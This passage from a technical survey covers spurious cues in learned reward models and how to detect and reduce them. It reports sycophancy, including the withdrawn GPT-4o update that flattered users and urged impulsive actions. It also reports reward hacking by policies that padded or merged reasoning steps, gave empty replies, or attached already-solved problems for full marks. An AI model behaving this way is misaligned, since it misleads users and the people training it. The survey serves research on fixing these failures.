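Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Because of how the researchers chose the questions, every model had picked the right answer before the user suggested anything. AllenAI-Llama-8B switched to the wrong answer more than half the time when the user proposed it.

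The second column is a rough check on how much of this is agreement with the user. Some models abandoned the right answer even when the user endorsed it, so the change in wording alone must have affected them. The DeBERTa model went from choosing the right answer every time to choosing it 60% of the time when the user supported it. It agreed about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, so its 63% is weak evidence of sycophancy. Skywork-Qwen-8B is a more convincing case, because it chose the wrong answer 4% of the time after a correct suggestion and 24% of the time after an incorrect one.

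Agreement with the user is a useful cue if users are usually right, and sometimes a good response requires it. If a user says they are vegetarian, a recipe without meat is better because it fits what they said. This makes agreement harder to isolate than length. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the agreement cue from the models' internal representations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

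The test doesn't show how reward models treat views from earlier turns, because the user's suggestion was in the same message as the question. A reward model reads the whole conversation, so it could apply the same preference to a view the user stated ten turns earlier. But the effect might weaken with distance or grow as the user repeats the view, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

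### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a sycophantic policy is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

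OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable responses.

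In its first statement, quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Offline tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users. Those results were a weak safeguard because they partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal. If people tend to like responses that agree with them, a sycophantic model will do well on both.

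The thumbs-based signal may not have been causally confused in the strict sense. If people gave a thumbs-up because a response agreed with them, agreement was part of their standard, and a reward model that learned this would have reproduced their judgments correctly. The mistake would be optimising for that standard. If people instead rewarded helpful responses that were also agreeable, agreement was a spurious cue. OpenAI has not published an analysis that distinguishes these cases or results from training with each change removed, so its account of the causes is informed opinion rather than an experimental finding.

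### Memory in the policy and memory in the reward model

ChatGPT's memory feature lets the policy use information about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. These observations are about the finished model's behaviour, so they don't establish that a reward model had access to users' memories or used them as a cue.

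Suppose a user told ChatGPT last month that they distrust their doctor. A policy with memory can bring this up today and agree with it. There are at least three ways that training could have led to this:

- A reward model that also reads the stored memory could give a higher score to the response for agreeing with it.
- A reward model without the memory could teach the policy to agree with views in the current conversation, and the policy could extend the habit to remembered ones.
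- The user could give a thumbs-up because the response matches a view they remember expressing. A reward model fitted to that rating without access to the memory would be missing a cause of the label, and might credit something else, such as a warm tone.

Only the first requires a reward model with a long history. In the third, access to the memory might help, because the model could then attribute the rating to agreement instead of tone. Developers would still have to decide separately whether to reward that agreement. The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence that a feedback signal can favour agreement, but weak evidence about the effect of giving a reward model more history.

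### Scoring reasoning step by step

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, given the problem and the steps before it. It is history-dependent by design, because whether a step is correct usually depends on earlier steps. Developers often use these models for mathematics, where scoring each step can give a policy more detailed feedback than checking only the final answer.

Most process reward models learn from labels on single steps, not from preferences. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, contains about 800,000 human labels marking steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. Other datasets use automatic labels. Whether a step is correct is a more definite question than which of two responses is better, so the results below may not carry over directly to preference-trained models.

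A policy can gain from extra steps if the reward model accepts most steps regardless of quality. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point out that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first error. They argue that this imbalance biases models toward accepting steps. One widely used model, Qwen-PRM-7B, labelled 95% of correct steps as correct but only 31% of incorrect steps as incorrect. If an accepted step earned one point and a rejected step lost one, a policy trained with this model would gain about 0.4 points on average from each wrong step. GenPRM-7B erred in the other direction, rejecting 74% of incorrect steps but accepting only 52% of correct ones.

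### Adding, merging and dropping steps

The effect on a policy depends heavily on how the training method combines the step scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train policies in several ways. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, did the same with a model whose labels came from another language model, which checked each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The policies found different exploits:

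| Study | How step scores entered the reward | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sum of the scores | Write preliminary thinking without solving the problem |
| Cheng and colleagues | Lowest score, with an average subtracted at every step | Put everything into one very long step |
| Cheng and colleagues | Lowest score, with a different correction | Eventually give irrelevant or empty replies |
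| Rahman and colleagues | Share of steps marked correct, plus a verdict on the whole solution | Split simple operations into many steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Step scores divided by the number of steps, plus the verdict | Put the whole solution into one step |

Summing the scores caused the fastest failure. Thinking steps, such as announcing a plan, received high scores, while attempts to solve the problem risked an error. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the policy's average score on mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Using only the lowest score in each solution removed the benefit of adding safe steps. That policy reached 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% of a policy trained by checking final answers. But after about 270 updates it too began to exploit the reward model, with replies such as "Thank you." The reward model scored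 each step without information about whether more steps would follow, and "Thank you" was not an error as an opening step.

Splitting correct steps into smaller ones raises the reward because wrong steps become a smaller share of the total. If one step in four is wrong, 75% are correct. If the policy splits the other three into seven, 87.5% are correct, although the mathematics hasn't changed. In Rahman and colleagues' method, the share of correct steps had a weight of 0.4, so this would add only 0.05 to the reward. However, their training algorithm compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all 16 get the same overall verdict, only the step share distinguishes them, and the division magnifies even tiny differences. On one problem about number bases, the policy used 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 after 270, reaching the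 same correct answer both times.

The two cases of merging steps have a common cause. In Rahman and colleagues' version, a fully correct solution of $K$ steps earns $1/K$ for each step, so the total is 1 however many steps it has. But the algorithm subtracts the average step reward $\mu$ once per step and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, so the training signal for the start of the solution includes

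$$\frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}.$$

When $\mu$ is positive, this falls with every extra step. Cheng and colleagues found the same bias in their own method, which subtracts an average at each step.

In these cases, the policy would have an incentive to change the number of steps even if each step were judged perfectly. The fault lies in the formula, not in a false cue that the reward model has learned. Another of Rahman and colleagues' experiments did involve a weakness in the reward model. They ignored step verdicts that conflicted with the verdict on the whole solution, and without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy's solutions kept getting longer. The reward model had trouble checking long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong.

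When Rahman and colleagues didn't restrict the format, the policy also learned to pad its solutions with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model scored the attached problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. With format rules and a reward based only on the final verdict, the best policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the true answers. So process reward models can work well once developers have blocked the easiest ways to exploit them.

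### Wordier steps

Length can also mislead a process reward model within a single step. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened existing reasoning steps, either by repeating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily with the same meaning. The longer versions consistently got higher scores. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the length themselves and kept the reasoning fixed. The models were trained on human and automatic correctness labels, so a bias toward length can arise without preference data.

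*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that process reward models barely react to superficial changes of style but often fail to penalise corrupted reasoning. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible if lengthening a step affects the score more than other changes of style do. Both suggest that a policy could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

Rewards that count steps directly are an even simpler case because they involve no learned model. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that language models exploited rewards meant to encourage longer and more complex reasoning. But *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that earned a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning and showed no obvious padding. It wrote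 about six lines on average, and its correct solutions had more lines than its incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a higher share of lines containing arithmetic. The bonus stopped growing at three lines, so it gave the policy no incentive to add more.

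## How can reliance on a spurious history feature be detected?

The most direct test is to change an agent's history while keeping fixed everything the true reward depends on, and see whether the reward model's score changes. Early and colleagues did something close to this with hand-written runs. More often, researchers have measured which inputs affect the score, how far the learned reward is from the true one, or how far the trained policy strays from the training data. These measurements have identified confused reward models, but each can miss a spurious cue, especially one in the agent's history.

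| Test | What it needs | Does it need the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The reward model and a few trajectories | No, but someone must know which inputs should matter |
| EPIC distance | The reward for each step from both functions | Yes |
| KL divergence | A policy trained on the reward model | No |
| Probe trajectories, including the two-by-two test | Hand-written runs | Only how certain past events affect it |
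| Length-matched pairs | Labelled pairs of various lengths | No, preference labels are enough |
| Comparison with a model denied the history | A second reward model | No, preference labels are enough |
| Accuracy on shifted data | Labelled pairs in which the cue no longer predicts the label | No, preference labels are enough |

### Gradient saliency

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) computed the gradient of a learned reward with respect to each input, which measures how much the reward changes when that input changes slightly. The resulting map shows which inputs matter most at a given step. For larger images they used occlusion maps instead, blurring one region at a time and recording how much the predicted reward changed. They recommend using these maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with hand-made inputs.

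Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on the true reward for each step, rather than on preferences, in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The model received the images before and after each step. The true rule uses the earlier image to locate the goal, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the gradients were large only for the later image. The researchers guessed that the model gave 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. When they deleted the goal from the images, the model gave a reward close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal.

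Michaud and colleagues' reward model for Seaquest relied on a history feature. The score display, a running total of the player's points, affected the model's output more consistently than any other part of the screen. The model received the last four frames, so it could predict a reward from a recent change in the display. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late for this, and the ball's position mattered most. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display from such experiments, as Brown and colleagues did in theirs.

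Saliency doesn't show whether a false cue will harm the policy. When the score display was removed, the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540 points, 58% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward. With the display present, the policy trained on the learned reward had reached only 41%. The grid model's outputs also changed greatly on a grid with two goals, yet policies trained on them there were almost as good as those trained on the true reward.

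Tien and colleagues computed gradients for every step of a run by the trained policy and mapped how widely each input varied during the run. They needed both to explain the spinning arm in Reacher, because the gradient for joint speed was small, easy to dismiss on its own, and mattered only at the very high speeds the policy reached.

Reading a saliency map also requires knowing what a correct one would look like. In Feeding, the reward should depend on the position of the spoon, so a large gradient there does not by itself indicate a problem. The gradient was wrong because it stayed positive after the spoon had passed the mouth, when it should have become negative.

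Gradients have two further problems with history. They describe the effect of small changes, but an event such as collecting a key either happens or doesn't. Moving an agent slightly within an empty part of the square therefore doesn't show what would have happened if it had entered the key zone. In a recurrent model, a large gradient for the memory state shows that the model uses its memory, but not whether the memory holds the key or the time spent near the treasure.

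### Distance from the true reward

Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still favour the same policies. Doubling every reward makes no difference. Neither does a bonus for approaching the goal, if the agent has to pay it back when it moves away. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores such differences, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It removes the refundable bonuses from both functions and then computes the correlation $\rho$ between them over a chosen set of steps. The distance is

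$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, 1 means perfect disagreement, and about 0.707 means no correlation at all.

Whether reliance on a spurious history feature can be detected depends heavily on which steps are chosen for the test. Tien and colleagues compared a small and a large reward model with the true reward, first on the reward models' training data and then on data from policy training.

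| Hidden layers of the reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| 256, 256 and 256 units | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |

On the training data, the larger model looks slightly better. On the policy's data, its rewards had no correlation with the true ones.

Gleave and colleagues constructed an extreme case in a task where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward, and that of a reward learned from preferences, using steps from different policies:

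| Source of the steps | Mirage | Learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |

On the expert's steps, Mirage is 2,000 times closer to the true reward than the learned reward is. But policies trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for policies trained on the learned reward and −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. Only the mixture revealed the problem, because it got around the wall often enough and then moved away from the goal.

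The EPIC distance can also be too coarse. In Feeding with distractors, Tien and colleagues found that labeling noise made the policy much worse but increased the distance on the policy's data only from 0.130 to 0.164. Both values correspond to correlations of about 0.95 or higher. EPIC worked better when the food was missing from the inputs. The distance on the training data was then 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the food was included, so the fault could be detected without any data from the policy.

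A small EPIC distance does limit how much a policy can lose. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss in true return is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the chosen steps under-represent what the policies do. But if the true reward has about the same size at every step, this guarantees nothing once the distance exceeds about 0.125, because the limit is then larger than any possible loss. *STARC* (2023) argues that the useful quantity is the loss relative to the total reward at stake, and proves that EPIC provides no bound of that kind.

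The true reward is rarely available outside simulations, so Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, since a result that several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. This would not help if all the models rely on the same spurious cue. In Seaquest, for example, nearly all of the reward functions that Brown and colleagues sampled favoured the idle policy.

EPIC also assumes that a reward depends only on a single step. To apply it to a history-dependent model, a researcher would have to add the history to the state. But EPIC removes refundable bonuses by pairing independently sampled states, and many of these pairs would then combine histories that could never follow one another. Comparing whole trajectories avoids this problem. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by how similarly it and the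 true reward rank a set of trajectories. These rankings can reflect any effect of history, but the method still requires the true reward and a large, varied set of trajectories.

### How far the policy strays from its training data

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different one probability distribution is from another. Let $p$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the reward model's training data and $q$ the distribution that the policy produces. Tien and colleagues used the sum of the divergences in both directions:

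$$E_{p}\!\left[\ln\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\right] + E_{q}\!\left[\ln\frac{q(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\right].$$

They couldn't calculate these probabilities directly, so they trained a classifier on 50 trajectories from each source to predict which source a pair came from. They used its log-odds to estimate the logarithms in the formula.

In Feeding, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model could observe the food and 45.7 when it could not. If the two terms of the sum were equal, the classifier's typical odds in favour of the right source would be about 11 to 1 in the first case and 8 billion to 1 in the second. The policy trained without the food information had therefore moved almost entirely outside the reward model's training data.

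Measuring the divergence between a policy and the training data doesn't require the true reward, but the result is only a warning sign. A policy can diverge because it performs better than anything in the data, and one that stays close to the data can still perform badly. In Reacher with the largest dataset, labeling noise slightly reduced the divergence, from 7.4 to 6.7, although noise generally harmed the policies.

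The classifier also processes each pair separately, so it can't detect a change in the order of the pairs. An agent that crosses the treasure zone before fetching the key may visit the same positions as one that fetches the key first. Giving the classifier whole segments or memory states would address this, but Tien and colleagues did not test this proposal.

### Probe trajectories

A probe trajectory is a run that a researcher writes by hand and feeds to the reward model. The researcher records the score and memory state at each step, and knows what the memory should contain because they chose the events.

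Early and colleagues wrote four probes for each of their tasks. In one probe for their modified Lunar Lander, the craft lands and then slides off the pad before its 50 steps are up. The memory state correctly stayed in the region for an unfinished landing. In the Timer task, a probe that jumped in and out of the treasure zone showed that the model's timing was uncertain around step 50. A probe also revealed the drifting memory in the Key task, which the low average errors on test data had not shown.

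Probes need no trained policy and only partial knowledge of the true reward. The researcher has to know that the key matters and that waiting does not, but not how many points the treasure is worth. But a probe can find only the faults that someone thinks to look for. It may also be so unusual that the model fails for reasons unrelated to the suspected cue.

A stricter version uses pairs of probes that end in the same state with the same action and differ in only one past event. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses a similar edit to study spurious correlations in the stored memories of language model agents. A language model rewrites the segment of a trajectory that contains the suspected cue and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper also tests whether the correlation disappears after controlling for its supposed common cause, and it classifies a correlation as spurious only if both tests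 indicate that it is.

### A two-by-two test

In the Key task, having the key should affect the score and time spent in the treasure zone should not. Combining the two gives four histories. In the made-up scores below, every run ends with the same action at the same position in the treasure zone, and the score is the reward for that last step alone:

| Reward model | Key, short stay | Key, long stay | No key, short stay | No key, long stay |
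|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No memory | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Uses only the length of the stay | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Remembers the key but drifts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If a model relies on a false cue, its reward differs between a short and a long stay even when the agent's possession of the key is the same. If most of the training data combine the key with a long stay or no key with a short one, the first, third and fourth models all fit them well. Testing the other two histories, a short stay with the key and a long stay without it, distinguishes the models. The drifting model fails in only one of the four histories, so averaging over the grid would halve the measured effect of a longer stay, from 0.8 without the key to 0.4.

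All four runs should also have the same number of steps, so an agent with a short stay should spend the remaining time in an empty part of the square. A difference between a short and a long stay then can't come from elapsed time alone. With a preference-trained model, the test should use differences between scores, because their absolute level is arbitrary.

The complete grid is a proposal. The failed probe of Early and colleagues covers only the history with no key and a long stay. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a related test for text classifiers, which sorts training examples by whether a suspected cue is present and whether the label agrees with it. The most informative examples are those where the cue is present but the label contradicts it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, the researchers test the cue again by editing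 the text.

The same grid could test whether a language reward model relies on earlier turns, though this too is a proposal. The two factors would be whether a response is correct and whether it agrees with an opinion the user gave ten turns earlier. For each history, the researcher would compare the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so that the part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The main difficulty is making the edits carefully. *DynaCF* (2026), which edits surface features of responses, uses fixed substitution rules instead of free rewriting, discards versions that have changed too much, and keeps the numbers in mathematics and code unchanged.

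### Length-matched pairs and a model without the history

Brown and colleagues compared only the first part of each recording to remove the effect of length. A fuller test, again a proposal, would sort labelled pairs by whether the preferred trajectory is longer, equally long or shorter. A model with accuracies of 95%, 75% and 40% in these groups would be relying heavily on length. Accuracy at equal length shows whether the model has learned anything else, but it can't reveal a constant reward per step, because that adds the same amount to both trajectories. If the model has a clock, the segments should also begin at the same step.

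Even a large drop in the third group does not prove that there is a false cue, because labelers may have a good reason to prefer longer trajectories, or the pairs may be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to length. Where idling has no value, adding idle steps to an existing trajectory is a cleaner check because length is the only relevant thing that changes.

Researchers can also train a second reward model on the same comparisons without the history. Kim et al. and Yuan et al. compared models with and without history, but judged them by the policies they produced on ordinary tasks. A researcher could instead test both models on ordinary held-out pairs and on pairs where the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. If history improves accuracy on the ordinary pairs but reduces it on the others, the model with history is probably using a spurious cue. If history improves accuracy on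 both, it probably supplies a causal feature. Researchers have not yet tried this test with a planted history cue.

The model without history may also be confused, though, so it is not a neutral standard. In the Key task, it has to attribute reward to something other than the key, and both models could then fail on the shifted pairs. Truncating the inputs to a model trained with history is quicker than training a second model, but the model may fail simply because it has never received such short inputs.

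### Accuracy on shifted data

Ordinary validation accuracy is a weak indicator of whether a reward model relies on a false cue. When Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on two of their cube tasks, every training method achieved at least 94% accuracy on the picking comparisons with the original colours. The methods differed much more when the colours were swapped, with accuracy ranging from 54% to 82%.

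In another set of robot tasks, Hwang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy on shifted data and the success rate of policies trained with that model. The correlation between rankings on the two measures was 0.93. Ordinary validation accuracy, by contrast, did not reliably predict policy performance in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Hwang and colleagues don't state how many models the correlation covers, and the experiment compared only four training methods with three random seeds each. It also tested a new task, picking up and placing a puck without a wall in the way, after training on three related tasks, rather than reversing one known cue. In the experiment with swapped colours, they report that policy success followed the same trend as accuracy, but give no correlation.

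Shifting the data requires guessing which cue to break. In three of Chen and colleagues' grid worlds, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of training environments, and the test environments remove this pattern. This works for cues that belong to the environment. But the ripples in the glass of water depend on what the agent does, so the training and test environments for those tasks are identical. A shifted test would need runs in which the agent stands still in the wrong place. Many history features pose the same problem because the agent's own actions produce them.

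A developer who doesn't know which cue to break can expose it by training a policy on the reward model and asking people to compare the policy's trajectories. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* supports this approach for language models. Reward models that were accurate on responses from a standard dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy alone was not enough, and the best predictor of improvement under the true reward also included how much the scores varied among the policy's responses.

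The early policy's behaviour may not be varied enough for this purpose. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much a policy can lose by training on a reward that developers have corrected with additional labels. The bound depends on the remaining error in the labelled data and on how well those data cover a range of behaviour between a policy trained on the corrected reward and one trained on the true reward. If the policy often does something that the labelled data almost never contain, the bound becomes very large. For example, an agent might learn to wait for its memory to drift, and labelers could catch it only if some of the trajectories they compare include the wait.

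## What makes a reward model rely less on spurious cues?

A reward model relies less on a spurious cue when its training data include examples where the cue appears without the causal feature, or the reverse. Developers can add such comparisons or ask labelers to explain their choices. They can also change the model so that it keeps less information about the cue. This has worked well in some tests, although it isn't always clear why. Trying to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data has worked less well. Removing a history input is the simplest remedy, but it also removes any causal feature that the input carried.

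### Comparisons in which cause and cue disagree

Adding more comparisons of the same kind does little to stop a reward model from relying on a systematic correlation, so the new comparisons have to break that correlation. Brown and colleagues did this in Seaquest by adding a long recording of idle play with a score of zero. Using clips of equal length also works, because the model then can't favour either clip for its number of steps.

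A developer can also add ties, which are pairs of equal quality that differ in the suspected cue. In the example of the large red box and the small blue box, the comparisons determined only the sum of the weights on size and colour, so models that divided this sum differently fitted the data equally well. A tie would pair a large red box with a large blue one and let each win half the time. The average penalty on this pair is 0.69 for a model that uses only size, 0.81 for one that weights size and colour equally, and 1.13 for one that uses only colour.

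In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues make ties for language models by pairing the preferred response from an existing comparison with a version that changes the cue but keeps the quality about the same. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. The tie's effect on the model's weights is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with $m=2$ has about 15 times the effect of one with $m=0.1$, and a tie with $m=0$ has none. A developer can score a large pool of ties and keep those with the biggest differences. In simple statistical models, neural networks and language models, ties selected this way reduced reliance on cues about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

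The mathematics behind this holds only while the ties have a small total weight in training. A tie can also increase reliance on a cue, because the model readjusts its other weights. The larger difficulty is that someone has to suspect the cue and be able to change it without changing the quality. Changing a cue in text may only take some rewriting, but changing a history feature may take a new run. In the Key task, a useful tie would pair two runs without the key, one waiting in the treasure zone and the other in an empty corner. Both have a true return of zero, so training would penalise a memory state that drifts towards "key" during the wait. Moya and colleagues did not test ties between runs of an agent.

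### Choosing which runs to compare

Chen and colleagues try to learn more from the runs a developer already has. Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), keeps a ranked list of runs and adds to it one run at a time. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights $\theta$ instead of a single value for each. When this distribution is wide, the model's reward estimates are uncertain.

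To choose the next run $\xi$, IMPEC estimates how much the run's rank $\psi$ in the current list $T$ would reduce that uncertainty:

$$I(\theta;\psi \mid T,\xi) = H(\theta \mid T,\xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi,T,\xi).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In practice, IMPEC draws ten sets of weights from the distribution and favours runs that the ten resulting models rank differently. The labeler then compares the chosen run with runs already in the list until its place is clear. The reward model's estimate narrows the search, so this takes only a few comparisons. If the labeler calls two runs equally good, they share a place.

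Once a run has a place in the list, that place implies how it compares with every other run there, and IMPEC adds all those comparisons to the training data. A full list of 30 different runs implies 435 comparisons. The added comparisons contain no new judgments, but they make unusual runs affect what the model learns. In the tasks with the glass of water, runs where the agent stands still in the wrong place are rare, but a single such run in the list would appear in up to 29 comparisons.

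All methods had the same limit on queries. IMPEC used 150 of its 300 queries for ranking in four of the grid worlds and 200 of its 600 in the other two, and used the rest on random pairs. The table gives the true returns of the trained policies, averaged over five seeds. It includes an older method that picks informative pairs but doesn't build a ranking. The p-value is the probability that IMPEC would outperform ordinary learning by at least the observed margin if the two were equally good.

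| Task | Ordinary learning | Informative pairs, no ranking | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a changing goal | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC beat ordinary learning in all six tasks, and its lead was large in the three tasks with the water. The statistical support is weak, because only one of the six p-values is below 0.05, and a single such result is weaker evidence when six tests were run. In the separate test with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary learning failed six times. Picking informative pairs without ranking them also failed six times, and ranking randomly chosen runs failed four times. These results suggest that ranking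 matters, but the methods differ by only a few runs.

The saving in labels is clearer, since IMPEC needed only 300 questions to match the consistency of ordinary learning with 1,500 comparisons.

Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to labeling mistakes, and they kept the noise low in their experiments. IMPEC places each new run in a ranked list using a search that halves the list at each step, so one mistake can produce many wrong comparisons. Suppose the list has 29 runs and the new run is better than all of them. If the labeler mistakenly ranks it below the middle run, the search continues only in the lower half, and the new run ends up below 15 runs that are worse than it. IMPEC also works only with the runs it is given. If the agent never stands still in the wrong place in any of them, no ranking can reveal that calm water is a false cue.

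Tien and colleagues tried to add the missing behaviour to the training data by labelling what the policy did. After standard training of a reward model and a policy, they sampled ten new trajectories from the policy, and a simulated labeller compared these with each other and with all the older ones. The researchers then trained the existing reward model and policy a little further, and repeated the cycle 50 times. The reward models still had very low test error, and the policies still performed poorly.

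This was a preliminary test, and it doesn't show why the new comparisons failed to help. Each cycle continued from the previous reward model and policy, which may have made early mistakes hard to undo. The result still counts against the idea that labelling the policy's own behaviour is enough to remove a spurious cue.

### Asking for reasons

A labeler who picks the better of two trajectories could also say why. ReCouPLe, a method from Hwang and colleagues, uses short reasons such as "the cube is larger". A language model with fixed weights turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a third vector, $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$.

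ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

The reward then splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$. Training fits the Bradley-Terry formula to $r_\parallel$ alone, so that the stated reason has to account for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also adds the penalty

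$$\left(r_\perp(\tau_A) - r_\perp(\tau_B)\right)^2,$$

which pushes everything unrelated to the reason to score equally in both trajectories. The looser version only asks the difference along the reason to be the larger one. A further term stops $r_\parallel$ from taking over the entire reward, because the rest may still hold something useful about the task.

For the red and blue boxes, suppose size lies along the reason and colour lies at right angles to it. A model with one point for size and one for colour gets a penalty of 1 on every training pair, because the two boxes differ by one point in colour. Putting both points on size removes the penalty and gives the correct model.

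But the network learns what to represent along each direction, and it could learn to represent colour along the direction of the reason. If the larger box were red in every comparison, doing so would satisfy every term of the training objective. Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe on several tasks at once, with the larger cube red in some and blue in others. The reason was the same in every task, so colour alone could not account for it. The varied data probably did much to reduce the reliance on colour, and the shared reason gave the model evidence that the tasks had something in common.

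A standard model trained on the same mixture of tasks could also have used that variation, but it made much less use of it. The table shows accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours, and its ReCouPLe results are for the stricter version. The middle column shows results for a simpler method that also trains the model to score the stated reason but does not constrain the rest of the reward.

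| Inputs and number of training tasks | Task tested | Standard model | Reason score added | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object properties, two tasks | picking up | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Object properties, two tasks | placing | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Object properties, four tasks | picking up | 70.7% | 70.0% | 77.3% |
| Object properties, four tasks | pulling | 90.7% | 91.3% | 86.0% |
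| Camera images, two tasks | picking up | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Camera images, four tasks | picking up | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |

ReCouPLe helped most with camera images, where the standard model showed the most causal confusion, but in one case it did slightly worse than the standard model. When Hwang and colleagues dropped the term that restrains $r_\perp$, average accuracy in the two-task setting fell from 87% to 73%, close to the standard model's 71%. A stated reason therefore helps little unless training also discourages other explanations.

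ReCouPLe also made better use of extra data. Its accuracy on picking after the colour swap rose from 73% with 200 comparisons per task to 91% with 2,000. In the puck tasks, where floor colour was the false cue, the looser version reached 79% and 90%, compared with 37% and 23% for a standard model trained on both tasks.

Reasons can also help a reward model on a new task. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on pushing a puck, with and without a wall in the way, and on picking it up and placing it with a wall. They then tested the models on picking and placing without the wall. The standard model was right 55% of the time, little better than chance, while the stricter version of ReCouPLe was right 66% of the time. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also did better. However, accuracy fell from 89% to 84% on one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall.

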